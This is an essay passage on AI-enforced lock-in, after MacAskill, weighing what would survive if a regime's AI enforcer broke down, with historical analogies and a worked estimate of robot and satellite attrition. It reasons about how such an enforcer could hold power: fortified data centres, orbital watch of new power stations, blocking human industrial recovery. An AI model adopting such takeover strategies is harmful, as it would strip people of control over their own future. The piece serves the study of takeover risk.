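Escape velocity has little historical support so far. Many rulers have held power securely for ten years without going on to hold it for centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most therefore seem to have lost power for reasons other than ageing. However, all of them relied on human supporters, and MacAskill's argument is about what would happen if a ruler no longer needed any.

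### What would remain after the enforcer failed

Surveillance, bans and border controls would end when the machines enforcing them stopped working, though people might take some time to notice. A change in circumstances can undo a ban even while its enforcer is still in power. Isolated Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

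Other effects last without enforcement. MacAskill's earlier book gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. A crusade from 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It didn't return when the crusaders were gone. Destroying records can also have permanent effects. Spanish clergy burned Maya books in the 16th century, and only four are known to survive. An enforcer that controlled every digital archive could erase far more, perhaps including the evidence that people had ever lived differently.

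Resource depletion would also limit later societies. Metals would remain as scrap, which is often easier to use than ore. But a regime that burned the accessible oil and coal would leave its successors without the fuels that earlier industry relied on, and new deposits take millions of years to form.

Human extinction would be permanent even if every enforcer failed, although another civilisation might eventually arise on Earth. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop one if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. On this view, extinction mainly changes who lives here later.

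A population designed to approve of the regime is a harder case. Digital citizens would stop running when their computers failed. Loyalty learned only at school might fade within a few generations, as parents and teachers began to disagree. Inherited preferences could last much longer, though mutation and natural selection would gradually alter them. Such a population might also choose to rebuild the enforcer after a complete breakdown, and the lock-in would then resume.

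New rulers could also take over the old regime's tools. In January 1979, a committee appointed by Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's leader, took charge of Iran's oil strikes and began sending people back to work. The workers formed their own councils, which the new state later suppressed and absorbed, as Jafari recounts. When oil workers went on strike again in 2021, the authorities responded with dismissals and intimidation, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Oil Industry Workers Go on National Strike in Iran*. The oil workers had stopped one regime without gaining control of the next. If an AI enforcer failed, whoever seized its remaining robots and surveillance records might start a new lock-in with different values.

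### When both sides lose their infrastructure

A failing enforcer could stay dominant for some time because its opponents would often depend on the same power grid and factories. During the strike against the Kapp Putsch, the artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote in her diary that student volunteers kept the electric lights on in Berlin's western districts, while her own working-class district was dark and its water pumps were failing. The strike succeeded, but the strikers' neighbourhoods suffered. An enforcer with private power plants could similarly keep its data centres running while everyone else lost power.

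If industry collapsed, the enforcer would also have much less to prevent for a while, because nobody can equip a rival army or build a space rocket without factories. MacAskill notes that where defence is much easier than attack, weak powers can hold their territory against stronger ones. A few well-fortified data centres might therefore survive for years among hostile people armed only with rifles.

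This advantage would shrink as the machines wore out. Suppose the enforcer starts with a million armed robots that last ten years on average and builds no replacements. After about 70 years, only 1,000 remain, and each would have to watch an area about the size of Nepal to cover the Earth's land. If the enforcer could replace 90% of the robots that wore out, the same decline would take about 700 years. Meanwhile, a human population growing by 1% a year would double every 70 years, even without electricity.

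People would suffer more at first, because they can die within days without clean water, while an enforcer with stored energy could continue almost normally. Over decades the enforcer would become worse off, since people can live by farming but AI can't run without chips. To stay in power, it would have to keep people from rebuilding their industry for as long as its own was failing. It could do this with few weapons if it could see every new power station from orbit. But satellites typically last only 5 to 15 years, so it might lose them long before its last robots failed.
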